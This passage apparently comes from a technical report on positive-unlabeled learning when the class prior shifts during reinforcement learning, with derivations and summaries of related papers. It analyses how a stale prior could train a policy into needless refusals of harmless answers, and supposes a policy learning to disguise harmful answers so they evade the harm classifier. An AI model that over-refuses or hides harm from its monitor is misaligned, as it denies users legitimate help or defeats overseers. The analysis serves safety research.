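For a symmetric loss (one whose two penalties for a score add up to a constant) and no floor, the PU risk weights missed positives by 2π̂−π_t and false alarms by 1−π_t. Setting π̂ = 0.5 gives

(1−π_t) · (m + a) + constant,

where m is the share of positives missed and a the share of negatives flagged. Both errors have the same weight for every π_t. The effective prior is therefore always 0.5, and the best classifier is the one with the lowest *balanced error*, the average of m and a. It calls an output positive when p₊ is larger than p₋, and this rule does not change as the policy improves.

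With any other fixed value, the effective prior moves:

| True prior π_t | π̂ = 0.25 | π̂ = 0.5 | π̂ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | fails | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | fails | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | fails | 0.50 | 0.83 |

If π̂ is below 0.5, the effective prior falls as the true prior rises, and it reaches zero when π_t = 2π̂. From then on, the classifier labels nothing positive. A policy that learns from examples of success could therefore improve until its reward disappears. Because π_t cannot exceed 1, 0.5 is the lowest fixed π̂ that avoids this failure until the policy succeeds every time.

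With a constant effective prior, a good discriminator can be hard to tell from a bad one late in training. The factor 1−π_t multiplies both errors, so at π_t = 0.99 the two discriminators' losses differ by only a hundredth as much as their error rates. Sampling noise could easily hide a difference that small.

Xu and Denil's experiments meet the conditions of this derivation only approximately. They used log loss, which is not symmetric. With exact averages and a flexible enough classifier, a 50% cutoff still gives the same decisions, but the scores depend on π_t. At π̂ = 0.5, a state that is certainly a success scores 0.83 when π_t is 0.6 and 0.56 when π_t is 0.9, so its reward falls from 1.8 to 0.8 although the state is equally good. The floor also makes the derivation fail when π_t is low. At π_t = 0.05, the discriminator can label up to half the buffer successful, which can reduce precision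 to 10%.

Log loss may also explain why π̂ = 0.25 worked for walking, where near-expert performance probably raised π_t above 0.5. An example that was certainly a success would then score less than 0.5, but still more than a failure. The imitation reward has no cutoff, so the policy could learn from the difference. The reward-model version has a cutoff at 0.5, and it used π̂ = 0.5 for walking.

### Fixed shares in other experiments

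*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill et al., 2018) tests more directly what happens when the assumed share is too low. Its policy follows instructions in a small grid world, such as putting a red circle above a blue square. A reward model learns from examples of correct arrangements as positives and states from the policy's replay buffer as negatives. The policy gets a reward of 1 for each state that the model gives a probability above 50% of being correct. As in GAIL, the policy's successes then count as negatives, which degrades the reward model and then the policy.

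To prevent this, Bahdanau and colleagues discard a fixed share of the buffer, the highest-scoring states, and use the rest as negatives. The share they keep corresponds to 1−π̂. Keeping 25% worked best, with stable training and a final success rate of 99.5%. When they kept more, which corresponds to a lower π̂, the policy learned faster at first but began to worsen after 100 to 200 million steps. One would expect this if the true share of correct arrangements started below the assumed share and later overtook it. The experiment doesn't test the 2π̂ limit, because the method discards states instead of subtracting a correction from the loss.

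*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) sets π̂ to 0.5 in every experiment and uses no floor. Apart from the log loss, this setup matches the conditions under which the effective prior stays constant. The paper's method, ORIL, learns from a fixed set of recordings, so the policy does not change the pool. Only about a quarter of the recorded robot-arm episodes were successful, but assuming 0.5 still worked well. On a task called Slide, ORIL's average return was 214, compared with 173 for a similar reward model that treated the pool as negative and 312 for training on the true reward. On a banana-stacking task, the three figures were 257, 232 and 300.

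Żołna and colleagues also doubled the data for four other tasks by adding only poor episodes. They had defined the top fifth of the original episodes as positive, so this cut the share of positives in the pool from about 18% to 9%, while π̂ stayed at 0.5. ORIL's return rose by 10% and 1% on two tasks and fell by 13% and 27% on the others. Copying everything in the recordings did worse on all four tasks than before the change, by 37% on one. This is some evidence that a fixed π̂ of 0.5 still works when the base rate changes. But the new episodes also changed what negatives looked like and gave the policy more bad behaviour to learn from, so the fixed prior may not have caused ORIL's two losses.

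In *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Du and Xu (2023) reverse the usual labels. Their demonstrations vary in quality, so they treat them as the unlabeled pool and the policy's behaviour as the labelled class. The prior is then the share of demonstrations that resemble the current policy, and this share also changes during training. On a simulated walking task, they varied the share of optimal demonstrations from 50% down to 17% and tried assumed priors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Performance depended only modestly on the choice, and 0.7 was usually best. They also tested the usual arrangement, with all demonstrations as positives and the policy's behaviour as the pool. It did about as well as plain GAIL or worse, because the poor demonstrations still had positive labels, which no choice of π̂ would correct.

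### Raising the assumed prior on a schedule

*On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2020) increases π̂ during training, smoothly from 0.1 to 0.7 in the main experiments. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image generator against a discriminator that separates real images from generated ones. The paper's version, PUGAN, uses real images as labelled positives, treats generated images as a mixture of good and bad ones, and applies the PU risk with the floor.

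They measure quality by FID, a distance between the generated and real images, so lower values are better. PUGAN had a lower FID than the corresponding ordinary GAN in 19 of 20 combinations of dataset and GAN type. For the standard GAN, it reduced the FID from 43.4 to 31.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 46.1 to 16.9 on small pictures of cats. These gains come from the PU risk and the schedule together. To study the prior by itself, Guo and colleagues trained on the cat pictures with two schedules and two fixed values:

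| Assumed prior | Result |
|---|---|
| Rises smoothly from 0.1 to 0.7 | Better than the fast schedule and fairly stable late in training |
| Rises from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, every 10,000 iterations | Worst average quality |
| Fixed at 0.3 | More stable than either schedule, with competitive quality |
| Fixed at 0.5 | Worst at first and best at the end, with large fluctuations |

Guo and colleagues suggest that π̂ = 0.5 did badly at first because few of the early images were good. The final result fits the account of a constant effective prior, though it comes from one dataset. Both schedules depended on the iteration count, not image quality, so π̂ may have risen much faster or more slowly than π_t. This would be hard to check because there is no independent definition of a good image to use in measuring π_t. For harmful outputs, a team could at least have reviewers label a sample to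 estimate it.

A method can also adapt its cutoff instead of its prior. In *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning*, Wang, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) start from a few labelled examples and search recordings of robots for episodes by one expert. They construct artificial negatives by combining states with mismatched actions, so their loss needs no assumed prior. In each round they train new classifiers, place the cutoff at a low point in the histogram of scores and use the episodes above it as the next set of positives. The share they accept can therefore change between rounds. However, the recordings stay the same, and the policy starts training only after the selection has settled.

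### A fixed prior when harm becomes rare

In the harm-labelled setting π_t falls, so a fixed π̂ ends up too high. Write L for the likelihood ratio p₊/p₋, which measures how much more common an output is among harmful outputs than among safe ones. Without the floor, the classifier flags an output when

L > (1−π_t) / (2π̂−π_t).

With π̂ = 0.1, this cutoff falls from 9 at the start of training to 5.2 when π_t has fallen to 0.01, while the cutoff that minimises errors rises to 99. The classifier therefore flags outputs on weaker evidence as harm becomes rarer, when it should require much stronger evidence. For example, outputs with L = 7 would go unflagged at the start, when 44% of them are harmful, but would be flagged at the end, when only 6.6% are.

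The running example has no such group. No safe outputs are overt, so overt outputs have an infinite L, while ambiguous outputs have an L of 2.25. Without the floor, the classifier therefore keeps flagging only the overt outputs, which make up 0.6% of the pool when π_t is 0.01. With the floor, its precision falls to π_t/π̂. The table gives the flagged outputs per 10,000, again for a classifier that can split the ambiguous group by a feature unrelated to harm.

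| True base rate | Harmful outputs | Flagged without the floor | Flagged with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 600, all harmful | 600, all harmful |
| 0.05 | 500 | 300, all harmful | 681, of which 340 harmful |
| 0.02 | 200 | 120, all harmful | 735, of which 147 harmful |
| 0.01 | 100 | 60, all harmful | 754, of which 75 harmful |

Harm falls by 90% while the number of alarms rises by 25%. A team that tracked its progress by the alarm rate would conclude that training was making the policy slightly worse.

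If the team labels safe outputs instead, the same training run raises π_t only from 0.9 to 0.99. A classifier with π̂ fixed at 0.9 then accepts an output when its chance of being safe is above 55%. It still accepts the ambiguous outputs, 98% of which are now safe, and rejects the overt ones.

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, use the harm-labeled setting in a loop. Their robots choose among skills, which are short sequences of actions. A state-skill pair is positive if a safety violation, such as a fall, follows within 10 steps. All other pairs are unlabeled, because a robot may have come close to a violation without having one. A risk predictor trains on demonstrations with the non-negative PU risk, then continues training on the robot's own experience. Before each decision, the planner samples 512 skills, keeps the 64 with the lowest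 predicted risk and samples again around those, for six rounds.

The method earned the most reward per violation in three of four simulated environments. In Cheetah, it scored 174 on this measure, compared with 147 for the next-best method. Removing the risk predictor, and with it the planning, made performance much worse in both environments where Zhang and Guo tried it. They mention that the prior can be estimated from positive and unlabeled data, but their ablations concern the predictor and the planning, so the results don't show how the method would respond to a stale prior. The method may be less sensitive to a stale prior than a filter with a fixed cutoff, since the planner only compares skills with each other.

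### How false alarms could lead to refusals

If the classifier's flags trigger penalties, its false alarms also change the policy. Suppose the ambiguous outputs in the example are answers to questions about household chemicals, and the policy could refuse to answer instead. A refusal is plainly safe and receives neither a reward nor a penalty. An answer receives a reward u for being helpful and a penalty λ if the classifier flags it.

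With the floor, π̂ = 0.1 and π_t = 0.01, the classifier flags about 39% of the ambiguous answers, although only 2.2% are harmful. The expected reward for answering is u − 0.39λ, so reinforcement learning favours refusing whenever u is less than 0.39λ. If only harmful answers were penalised, it would favour refusing only when u was less than 0.022λ. The stale prior therefore makes the expected penalty about 17 times too large. For example, if λ is 5 and u is 1, the expected reward for answering is −0.95 instead of 0.89.

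If the classifier's flags depend on a feature unrelated to harm, such as a certain phrase, the policy could avoid the penalty by dropping the phrase instead of refusing. Refusal is more likely if the classifier flags the topic itself, because then rewording a helpful answer would not avoid the penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) provides some indirect evidence from robotics. It randomly flipped rewards for reaching a goal. The robot could learn even when it often received no reward for a success, but performance dropped sharply as rewards for failures became more common. By analogy, wrongly penalising some safe answers might do little damage. But the robot's tolerance depends on still being rewarded for some successes, and a policy would get no such reward on a topic where the classifier flags every answer.

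The claim that a stale prior leads to refusals is therefore derived rather than shown by experiment. The experiments above measured robot performance, success in a grid world and image quality, and the policy could not decline a task in any of them.

### Replay buffers lag behind the policy

Even a team that measures π_t correctly at every step can put the wrong number into the loss. The right number is the base rate of the whole buffer, including its older outputs. Suppose π_t halves every 1,000 steps, and training draws evenly from a buffer that spans the last 2,000 steps. The oldest outputs then come from a policy with four times the current rate of harm. If the buffer spans k halvings, its base rate is

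(2^k − 1) / (k · ln 2)

times the current one, which is 2.16 for k = 2. At a current rate of 1%, the buffer's rate is 2.16%. A team that sets π̂ to 1% is below half the buffer's base rate, so with a symmetric loss the classifier flags nothing, not even the overt outputs.

| Steps in the buffer | Buffer's base rate relative to the current one | Chance of harm needed for a flag if π̂ is the current rate |
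|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.20 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 1.44 | 72% |
| 2,000 | 2.16 | above 100%, so no flags |
| 3,000 | 3.37 | above 100%, so no flags |

The failure begins at about 1,800 steps. It can happen even when the measurement is accurate, if the sample comes from the wrong place. For example, reviewers might read a random sample of the newest outputs rather than of the whole buffer, which would correctly measure only how harmful the policy is now. The faster the policy improves, the shorter the buffer must be to avoid this.

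The failure could also end by itself. Without flags there are no penalties, so π_t would probably stop falling. After another 2,000 steps, the buffer would contain only outputs from policies with about the same rate of harm, and the measured π_t would again be correct for the buffer. The classifier would resume flagging, harm would fall and the gap would reopen. Training might alternate between periods with and without penalties, although no experiment has tested this directly.

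Keeping older data makes the lag worse. Zhang and Guo add new experience to their existing data, so their pool still includes the original demonstrations. If violations become rarer during training, the base rate in the whole pool will fall more slowly than the base rate in the robot's recent behaviour.

The lag is much less dangerous in the safe-labelled setting. When 99% of current outputs are safe, 97.8% of the 2,000-step buffer is also safe, a difference that hardly matters. The gap is larger early in training if success is still rare. If the success rate doubles every 1,000 steps, the buffer's rate is 54% of the current one, so using the current rate overestimates the prior. The classifier keeps flagging, but with the floor, only about 54% of the states it calls successful may be real successes.

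Estimating the prior from the buffer avoids the collapse, because the estimate and the loss then use the same pool. But the resulting classifier suits the average of the last 2,000 steps rather than the current policy. In the harm-labelled example, its likelihood-ratio cutoff is 45, while the correct cutoff for current outputs is 99.

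## What if training changes the kind of harm and not only its rate?

Training against a classifier rarely produces pure label shift, because the training penalises only the harm that the classifier recognises. The remaining harm then looks less like the labelled positives, so both the labels and the base rate go out of date.

### Why penalties change the mix

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a term that keeps the policy close to its original version. Let s(x) be the classifier's harm score, λ the size of the harm penalty and β the weight of the closeness term. The best policy then multiplies each output's original probability by exp(−λs(x)/β) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Harmful outputs keep the same probabilities relative to one another only if they all have the same score, and the same is true of safe outputs.

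Even a perfect classifier fails this condition if it scores each output by its true chance of harm. In the running example, overt outputs score 1 and ambiguous ones score 0.2. If λ/β is 3, overt harm falls by 95% before rescaling, but ambiguous harm falls by only 45%. The overt share of harmful outputs drops from 60% to 12%. The ambiguous share of safe outputs also drops, from 17.8% to 10.6%.

The change is sharper if the classifier flags only the overt outputs and passes everything else. If training against it replaces 57 of the 60 overt outputs with refusals, which are plainly safe, the next 1,000 outputs contain 3 overt harmful ones, 200 ambiguous ones (40 harmful and 160 safe) and 797 plainly safe ones. The true base rate is then 0.043, and only 7% of the harmful outputs are overt, compared with 60% of the labelled positives.

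### One estimate, several explanations

The ratio estimator compares this new pool with the old positives. The overt outputs now cap the estimated base rate at 0.003/0.6 = 0.005, and the estimator returns that value. The error is the same as with biased labels in a fixed pool, except that here training caused the bias.

With this estimate, the classifier flags the 3 overt outputs and misses the other 40 harmful ones. Its measured recall is still 60%, because 12 of the 20 labelled positives are overt, but its true recall is 7%. The team would conclude that harm had fallen by 95% and that about two harmful outputs per thousand were getting through.

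That conclusion could be right. The team sees only the features of the new outputs, and the same features are consistent with very different amounts of harm:

| Harmful outputs among the 200 ambiguous ones | True base rate | Estimate from old positives | Harmful outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 3 of 5 |
| 40 | 0.043 | 0.005 | 3 of 43 |
| 120 | 0.123 | 0.005 | 3 of 123 |

In the last row, harm has become more common than before training. This could happen if the policy learned to phrase harmful answers to resemble ambiguous ones. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the classifier is right to pass the ambiguous outputs in the first two rows but not in the last, where 60% of them are harmful.

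Reading the three flagged outputs would not help, since they are harmful in every row. The team needs to read a random sample of the ambiguous outputs. A sample of 20 would contain an average of 0.2 harmful outputs in the first row, 4 in the second and 12 in the third. If 20% of the ambiguous outputs were harmful, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 1%.

The team can also check for a change in mix without reading any outputs. If the harm rate had fallen to 0.005 through label shift alone, the new pool should contain about 179 ambiguous outputs per thousand, but it contains 200. With 1,000 outputs this difference could be noise, but with 10,000 it would be clear. The team would then know that the mix had changed, but not whether the extra ambiguous outputs were harmful.

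### If the safe outputs keep their mix

In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, Hammoudeh and Lowd let the positives change in any way, as long as the negatives keep the same distribution. Their methods need the labelled positives, the old pool that those positives represent, a new pool, and the base rate of each pool, π_old and π_new.

The old positives are used only to work out what negatives look like. Let N(y) be the average loss on negatives if we treat them as class y. The usual PU subtraction on the old data gives

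N(y) = |E_old[ℓ(g(x), y)] − π_old E₊[ℓ(g(x), y)]| / (1−π_old).

Subtracting the negatives from the new pool then leaves the new positives. The resulting estimator, called PURR (positive-unlabeled recursive risk), is

|E_new[ℓ(g(x), +1)] − (1−π_new)N(+1)| + (1−π_new)N(−1).

The first term is the loss on the new positives, and the second is the loss on negatives. The absolute values replace the non-negative floor, so an impossible estimate below zero raises the loss instead of counting as zero.

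Hammoudeh and Lowd also present two-step methods. The first step trains a classifier on the old data and weights each output in the old pool by its chance of being negative. The second step trains a new classifier on the weighted outputs and the new pool. The table gives error rates in percent for PURR, for one of the two-step methods, for a method that assumes covariate shift (explained below), and for ordinary nnPU. The last column gives the error rate of a classifier trained on labelled examples from the new distribution.

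| Task | PURR | Two-step | Covariate shift | nnPU | Labelled new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd digits as positives, no shift | 10.0 | 11.6 | 8.6 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Same, but only 7s and 9s labelled | 9.4 | 8.3 | 26.8 | 35.1 | 2.8 |
| Cats and dogs labelled, planes and cars as new positives | 14.1 | 11.2 | 33.1 | 47.5 | 7.7 |
| Spam from 2005 labelled, email from 2007 as new pool | 27.5 | 25.1 | 34.6 | 40.5 | 0.6 |

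All their methods beat the two baselines on every shifted task, but nnPU was best when nothing had shifted. In the spam task, the legitimate email changed as well, from mostly Enron messages to mostly messages from a university server. The new methods still did better than the alternatives on that task, but they misclassified about a quarter of the emails.

A lower π_old consistently improved the new methods' performance, because it makes the negatives in the old pool easier to identify. That is encouraging for a team whose model's outputs were mostly safe to begin with. But π_new was between 0.40 and 0.56 in these tests, so the results don't show how well the methods find rare harm.

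### When both base rates are wrong

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested errors in the two priors by setting each one 20% too low, correctly, or 20% too high. On the digits, where both true values were 0.5, PURR's error rate was 9.2% with correct priors. It rose to 12.7% when both were too high and to 17.4% when both were too low. The highest error rate, 25.3%, occurred when π_old was too high and π_new was too low.

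This is because the formula multiplies the old data by (1−π_new)/(1−π_old). The ratio should be 1 here, and it stays at 1 if both priors are set to 0.6 or both to 0.4. Setting the old pool's prior to 0.6 and the new pool's to 0.4 raises it to 1.5. Wrong priors did less damage on newsgroup posts and photographs, where PURR's worst error rates were 18.7% and 20.8%, compared with 13.8% and 13.7% with correct priors. Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute this to the richer features from pretrained networks.

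When harm is rare, the ratio changes little, but small errors in it still matter. In the running example, the same 20% errors in opposite directions change the ratio by about 3%. PURR finds the harmful outputs by subtracting almost the entire pool, so it would subtract an extra amount equal to about 3% of the pool, when only 4.3% of the pool is harmful.

Hammoudeh and Lowd knew of no existing way to estimate π_new from these data, so they proposed one. The first-step classifier selects a sample of probable negatives from the old pool, and a standard estimator then treats these as the labelled class. In the example, 82.2% of the old safe outputs were plainly safe, and 79.7% of the new pool is. At most 0.797/0.822 = 96.9% of the new pool can therefore be safe, which gives an estimate of 0.031 for π_new. This is much closer to the true value of 0.043 than the 0.005 estimated from the old positives.

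### Are fixed negatives credible in a training loop?

The estimate of 0.031 is too low because the mix of safe outputs changed. The 57 new refusals raised the plainly safe share of safe outputs from 82.2% to 83.3%. If the policy had spread the freed probability proportionally over all its other outputs, the mix would have stayed the same and the estimate would have been exact.

Training that also discourages safe answers distorts the estimate much more. If the policy starts refusing half of the safe ambiguous requests, as it might after many false alarms, the pool then has 3 overt outputs, 120 ambiguous ones (40 harmful) and 877 plainly safe ones. Ambiguous outputs were 17.8% of the old safe outputs, so at most 0.12/0.178 = 67.5% of the new pool can have the old safe mix. The estimated harmful share is therefore 32.5%, although the true share is still 4.3%. Almost all of this supposed harm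 consists of refusals and other plainly safe outputs.

In effect, the assumption treats every new kind of output as harmful. A style of refusal that never appeared in the old pool would get a 100% estimated chance of being harmful, and the penalty would push the policy away from it. The assumption therefore fits safety training poorly, because safety training usually aims to produce new safe behaviour. The assumption is more plausible over a short stretch of training, or for spam filters, where senders of legitimate email have little reason to change how they write.

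Hammoudeh and Lowd tested weaker violations by changing the mix of two negative subclasses, such as ships and trucks, in the training data. Their methods tolerated some of this change, except for one two-step method on digits. They also cite an earlier result by Sakai and Shimizu that ordinary PU learning on the new pool is enough if only the negatives change, but that no method can work without further data or assumptions if both classes change arbitrarily.

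The first of these results favours the safe-labelled setting, where harmful outputs are the negatives. New kinds of harm cause no bias there, as long as the labelled safe outputs still represent the safe outputs in the pool.

### Finding unsafe behaviour by its distance from safe examples

Peng and Billard's *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* uses the safe-labelled setting without assuming that safe examples are representative. Its robots have a known goal, such as reaching a point quickly, but must infer from an expert's demonstrations which states to avoid. SCAR would require the expert and the policy to visit the safe states in similar proportions. Peng and Billard consider this unrealistic, so they assume only that every state is either safe or unsafe and that a classifier can separate the two.

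Each round of their method, PUCL, works as follows:

1. Run the current policy from the same starting points as the demonstrations, and keep the runs that earn more reward than the expert did. These runs probably cheated by passing through unsafe states.
2. Measure the distance from each state in these runs to the nearest demonstrated states, usually just the nearest one.
3. Label states beyond a chosen distance as unsafe, and add them to a memory buffer.
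4. Train an ordinary classifier on the demonstrated states and all the stored unsafe ones, then train the policy to avoid what it marks as unsafe.

The loss mostly leaves out undemonstrated states that are close to a demonstration, so it needs no class prior. But someone has to choose how far away a state must be to count as unsafe, and this choice acts much like a prior because a smaller distance marks more of the space as unsafe. Peng and Billard acknowledge that performance depends fairly strongly on this distance. For a simulated cheetah with 18 state variables, they set it by guessing a base rate, namely that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were unsafe.

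PUCL reached near-zero violation rates in two obstacle-avoidance tasks. In a task with hidden speed limits, its policy broke the limits in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for an existing maximum-entropy method. In repeated runs of the three-dimensional obstacle task, it found 94% of the unsafe region, but only 48% of what it marked as unsafe was unsafe. A robot arm can often take a wide detour, but a chatbot with the same error would avoid many harmless answers.

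The running example also breaks PUCL's assumption, because harmful and safe ambiguous outputs have the same features. If the safe demonstrations include ambiguous outputs, the harmful ones are at distance zero from a safe example, so PUCL can't detect them. It can detect new harm only when its features differ from those of every safe example.

### Why the classifier needs a memory

A successful policy stops visiting unsafe states, so the pool eventually contains no examples of them. Peng and Billard (2024) call this "constraint forgetting" in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, an earlier version of this work. With the maximum-entropy method, a classifier had found most of an obstacle by the 18th round. By the 26th, the policy moved almost exactly like the expert and the classifier had lost part of what it had learned. In the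 30th, the policy entered the unsafe region again.

To remedy this, they save some of the states that look most unsafe in each round and keep training on them. Without these saved states, the accuracy of the learned constraint kept oscillating after 2 million steps in an obstacle task. Saving them made little difference in a task with a single straight wall.

This earlier version does assume SCAR. It uses the same kind of classifier as Elkan and Noto's method, with a cutoff below one half to allow for safe states in the pool. The SCAR formula derives the cutoff from the share of safe states that are labeled, but Peng and Billard treated that share as a tuning parameter and used cutoffs of 0.2 or 0.3.

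A harm-labelled classifier should be less prone to forgetting, because its labelled positives stay in the training data after the policy stops producing similar outputs. It can still miss kinds of harm that were never labelled. Keeping a buffer of states presumed unsafe also carries a risk, because a safe state added by mistake will keep training the classifier to treat it as unsafe.

### If similar outputs remain equally risky

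Covariate shift methods allow for changes in how often the policy produces each kind of output, but they assume that outputs with the same features keep the same chance of harm. This assumption matches the exponential formula above. If penalties depend only on the features that the classifier uses, they change the number of ambiguous outputs but not the share of them that is harmful.

The method in the comparison above, by Sakai and Shimizu, gives each old output a weight, p_new(x)/p_old(x), estimated from the two pools. In the example, the weight is 0.003/0.06 = 0.05 for overt outputs and 1 for ambiguous ones. The new base rate is the old one multiplied by the average weight of the labelled positives:

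0.1 × (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.043.

This is exactly right, without any new labels. But it's right only because the example keeps the harmful share of ambiguous outputs at 20%. The same new pool gives a different answer under each assumption:

| What stays the same | Estimated harmful outputs per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The mix of harmful outputs | 5 |
| The mix of safe outputs | 31 |
| The chance of harm for each kind of output | 43 |

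If the policy had learned to disguise harm as ambiguous outputs, the true number could be 123 and all three estimates would be too low. Weighting also can't handle a kind of harm that was absent from the old pool, because there are no examples of it to weight. This helps explain why the method did badly when Hammoudeh and Lowd introduced new kinds of positives. Their tests changed mainly the positives, which suits their own assumption, and the weighting method's implementation was limited to simpler models than the neural networks they used.

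A classifier with the correct new base rate can still be wrong if it relies on the old mix of harms. Nakajima and Sugiyama designed their method for class-prior shift, so it learns a density ratio first and applies the new prior afterwards. With the correct prior of 0.043 but the old class distributions, this kind of adjustment estimates a 9% chance of harm for ambiguous outputs, when the true chance is 20%.

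Covariate shift methods need a large pool of outputs from when the labels were collected, as well as a current pool, so a team has to keep its old outputs. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) describes a 2025 ranking method with this requirement. The paper's own method doesn't need the old pool because it uses confidence information for a small number of positives.

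### If both classes can change

*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) allows any change in either class. Unlabeled-unlabeled learning starts from two pools with different, known shares of positives, which give two mixture equations that can be solved for the two class distributions. PU learning is the special case where one pool is entirely positive.

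Their method needs such a pair of pools from the old distribution and a much smaller pair from the new one. It estimates a separate weight for each combination of features and class, so the chance of harm for a given kind of output can change too. It then trains on the weighted old data and the new data together.

They used 2,500 examples in each old pool and 50 to 150 in each new one. The method was best, or statistically tied with the best, in six of seven combinations of dataset and shift. In every combination, at least one simpler method came within a percentage point or did better, but no simpler method was reliable across all seven. On photographs with partly new subclasses, training only on the small new pools gave 69% accuracy, compared with 83% for the full method. On digits where some labels had swapped, training only on the old pools gave 54%, compared with 72% for the full method.

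Errors in the assumed shares again reduced accuracy more when they were in different directions. On the photographs with new subclasses, accuracy was 84% with the correct shares of 0.7 and 0.3. It fell to 76% when each share was off by 0.195 in a random direction, but only to about 82% when all the errors were in the same direction.

For a harm classifier, the most natural new pair would be newly confirmed harmful outputs and a sample of current outputs. At a base rate of 0.017%, finding 50 harmful outputs by random review would mean reading about 294,000 outputs. The method would also require the share of harmful outputs in the current sample, which is π_t itself.

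## How can training cope with a base rate that keeps moving?

A team can re-estimate the base rate at each stage of training, choose a training method that doesn't need it, or pay reviewers to measure it. The right choice depends on what the base rate is for, because it serves two separate purposes in the PU risk.

### The prior's two jobs

Training uses a base rate in two ways. The first is to correct for hidden positives, the harmful examples in the unlabeled data, by subtracting the loss they add when they are treated as harmless. This correction needs the true base rate of the replay buffer. The second is to set the threshold by weighing missed harm against false alarms. The right weights depend on how bad each mistake is and on how common harm is where the team will use the classifier.

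The standard PU risk uses π̂ for both jobs. A team can separate them by minimising

C₁ρ · E₊[ℓ(g(x), +1)] + C₂(1−ρ) · (Eₚ[ℓ(g(x), −1)] − π_t E₊[ℓ(g(x), −1)]) / (1−π_t).

C₁ is the cost of a miss, C₂ is the cost of a false alarm, and ρ is the base rate in the setting where the team will use the classifier. Only π_t has to match the buffer. When both costs are 1 and ρ = π_t, this is the ordinary PU risk.

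The best classifier flags an output when its likelihood ratio L = p₊/p₋ is above

L* = C₂(1−ρ) / (C₁ρ).

If ρ follows π_t, the cutoff L* rises as harm becomes rarer, and the classifier flags less. The table shows this for the running example when pure label shift cuts the base rate from 10% to 1%.

| Threshold rule | Flagged per 1,000 at 10% | Flagged per 1,000 at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 60, all harmful | 6, all harmful |
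| A miss costs 10 times as much | 260, of which 100 harmful | 6, all harmful |
| Fixed cutoff, L above 2 | 260, of which 100 harmful | 186, of which 10 harmful |

When a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the classifier stops flagging ambiguous outputs once the base rate drops below 4.3%. That is correct for a filter on a deployed model, since at a base rate of 1% the extra flags would catch 4 harmful outputs and cause 176 false alarms. It is more questionable for a training penalty, because training would no longer discourage 40% of the remaining harm. The fixed cutoff still discourages that harm, but 95% of its flags are false alarms, which could teach the policy to refuse. Measuring π_t more accurately would not settle this trade-off, because the team still has to decide how much each kind of mistake should count.

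Separating the jobs also makes the subtraction less sensitive to errors in π_t. For a loss that counts mistakes, a small error in π_t changes the weight on misses by a fraction of about L* times the error. Suppose the true value is 0.01 and the team uses 0.005. Under the standard PU risk, the classifier stops flagging anything at that point. If the team fixes the threshold weights separately, the weight on misses falls by half at L* = 99, by 5% at L* = 9.9 and by 1% at L* = 2.

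A team can avoid choosing a threshold by using each output's log-odds of harm as its penalty. The log-odds are log L + log(ρ/(1−ρ)), where L is the output's likelihood ratio for harm and ρ is the base rate, so the base rate adds the same amount to every penalty. If each output is a complete reply, this constant doesn't change which replies the policy prefers. The team would still need to cap L, which is infinite for overtly harmful outputs.

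### Tracking the base rate without new labels

Once reviewers have measured the base rate of an early checkpoint (a saved version of the policy), the team may want to estimate a later checkpoint's base rate without reading more outputs. Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2026) propose an estimator for this, TCPU, in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*. It estimates the late pool's base rate, π_new, from that pool, the labelled positives, and the early pool with its known base rate, π_old.

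Under pure label shift, both pools mix the same positives with the same negatives. The average of each pool therefore lies on the line between the average positive and the average negative, and it moves towards the average negative as harm becomes rarer. Its distance from the average positive is proportional to one minus the base rate, so comparing the two pools' distances gives π_new.

TCPU measures these distances with a kernel, like the KM1 and KM2 estimators. Write φ₊, φ_old and φ_new for the kernel averages of the three samples. The estimate is

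π̂_new = 1 − (1−π_old) · ⟨φ_old−φ₊, φ_new−φ₊⟩ / ‖φ_old−φ₊‖²,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, a generalised dot product. The formula requires no classifier and no iterative optimisation.

If the kernel only checks whether two outputs belong to the same group, each average is a list of group shares. The shares of overt, ambiguous and plainly safe outputs are (0.6, 0.4, 0) for the positives, (0.06, 0.2, 0.74) for the early pool and (0.006, 0.18, 0.814) for the late pool. The late pool is 1.1 times as far from the positives as the early pool, so the estimate is 1 − 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.01, which is correct.

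TCPU doesn't require any outputs to be certainly harmful, provided that π_old is known. But an error in π_old carries over almost unchanged to the estimate of π_new. If the team thinks π_old is 0.12, the estimate for the late pool is 0.032, more than three times the true value. If it thinks π_old is 0.08, the estimate is −0.012. When Mielniczuk and colleagues varied the assumed value, the errors were larger for π_old = 0.5 than for 0.1 or 0.2. This is expected, because the formula multiplies the error by (1−π_new)/(1−π_old).

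Sampling noise is a problem too. With 1,000 outputs in each pool and 20 labelled positives, the standard error in the example is about 0.02, twice the base rate. With 100,000 outputs in each pool, it falls to about 0.004, most of which comes from the 20 labels. At that larger size, the simple ratio on overt outputs has a standard error of about 0.002, but it works only if overt outputs are always harmful.

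Mielniczuk and colleagues also prove a bound that a team can calculate from its own data. For the usual Gaussian kernel, the error is at most

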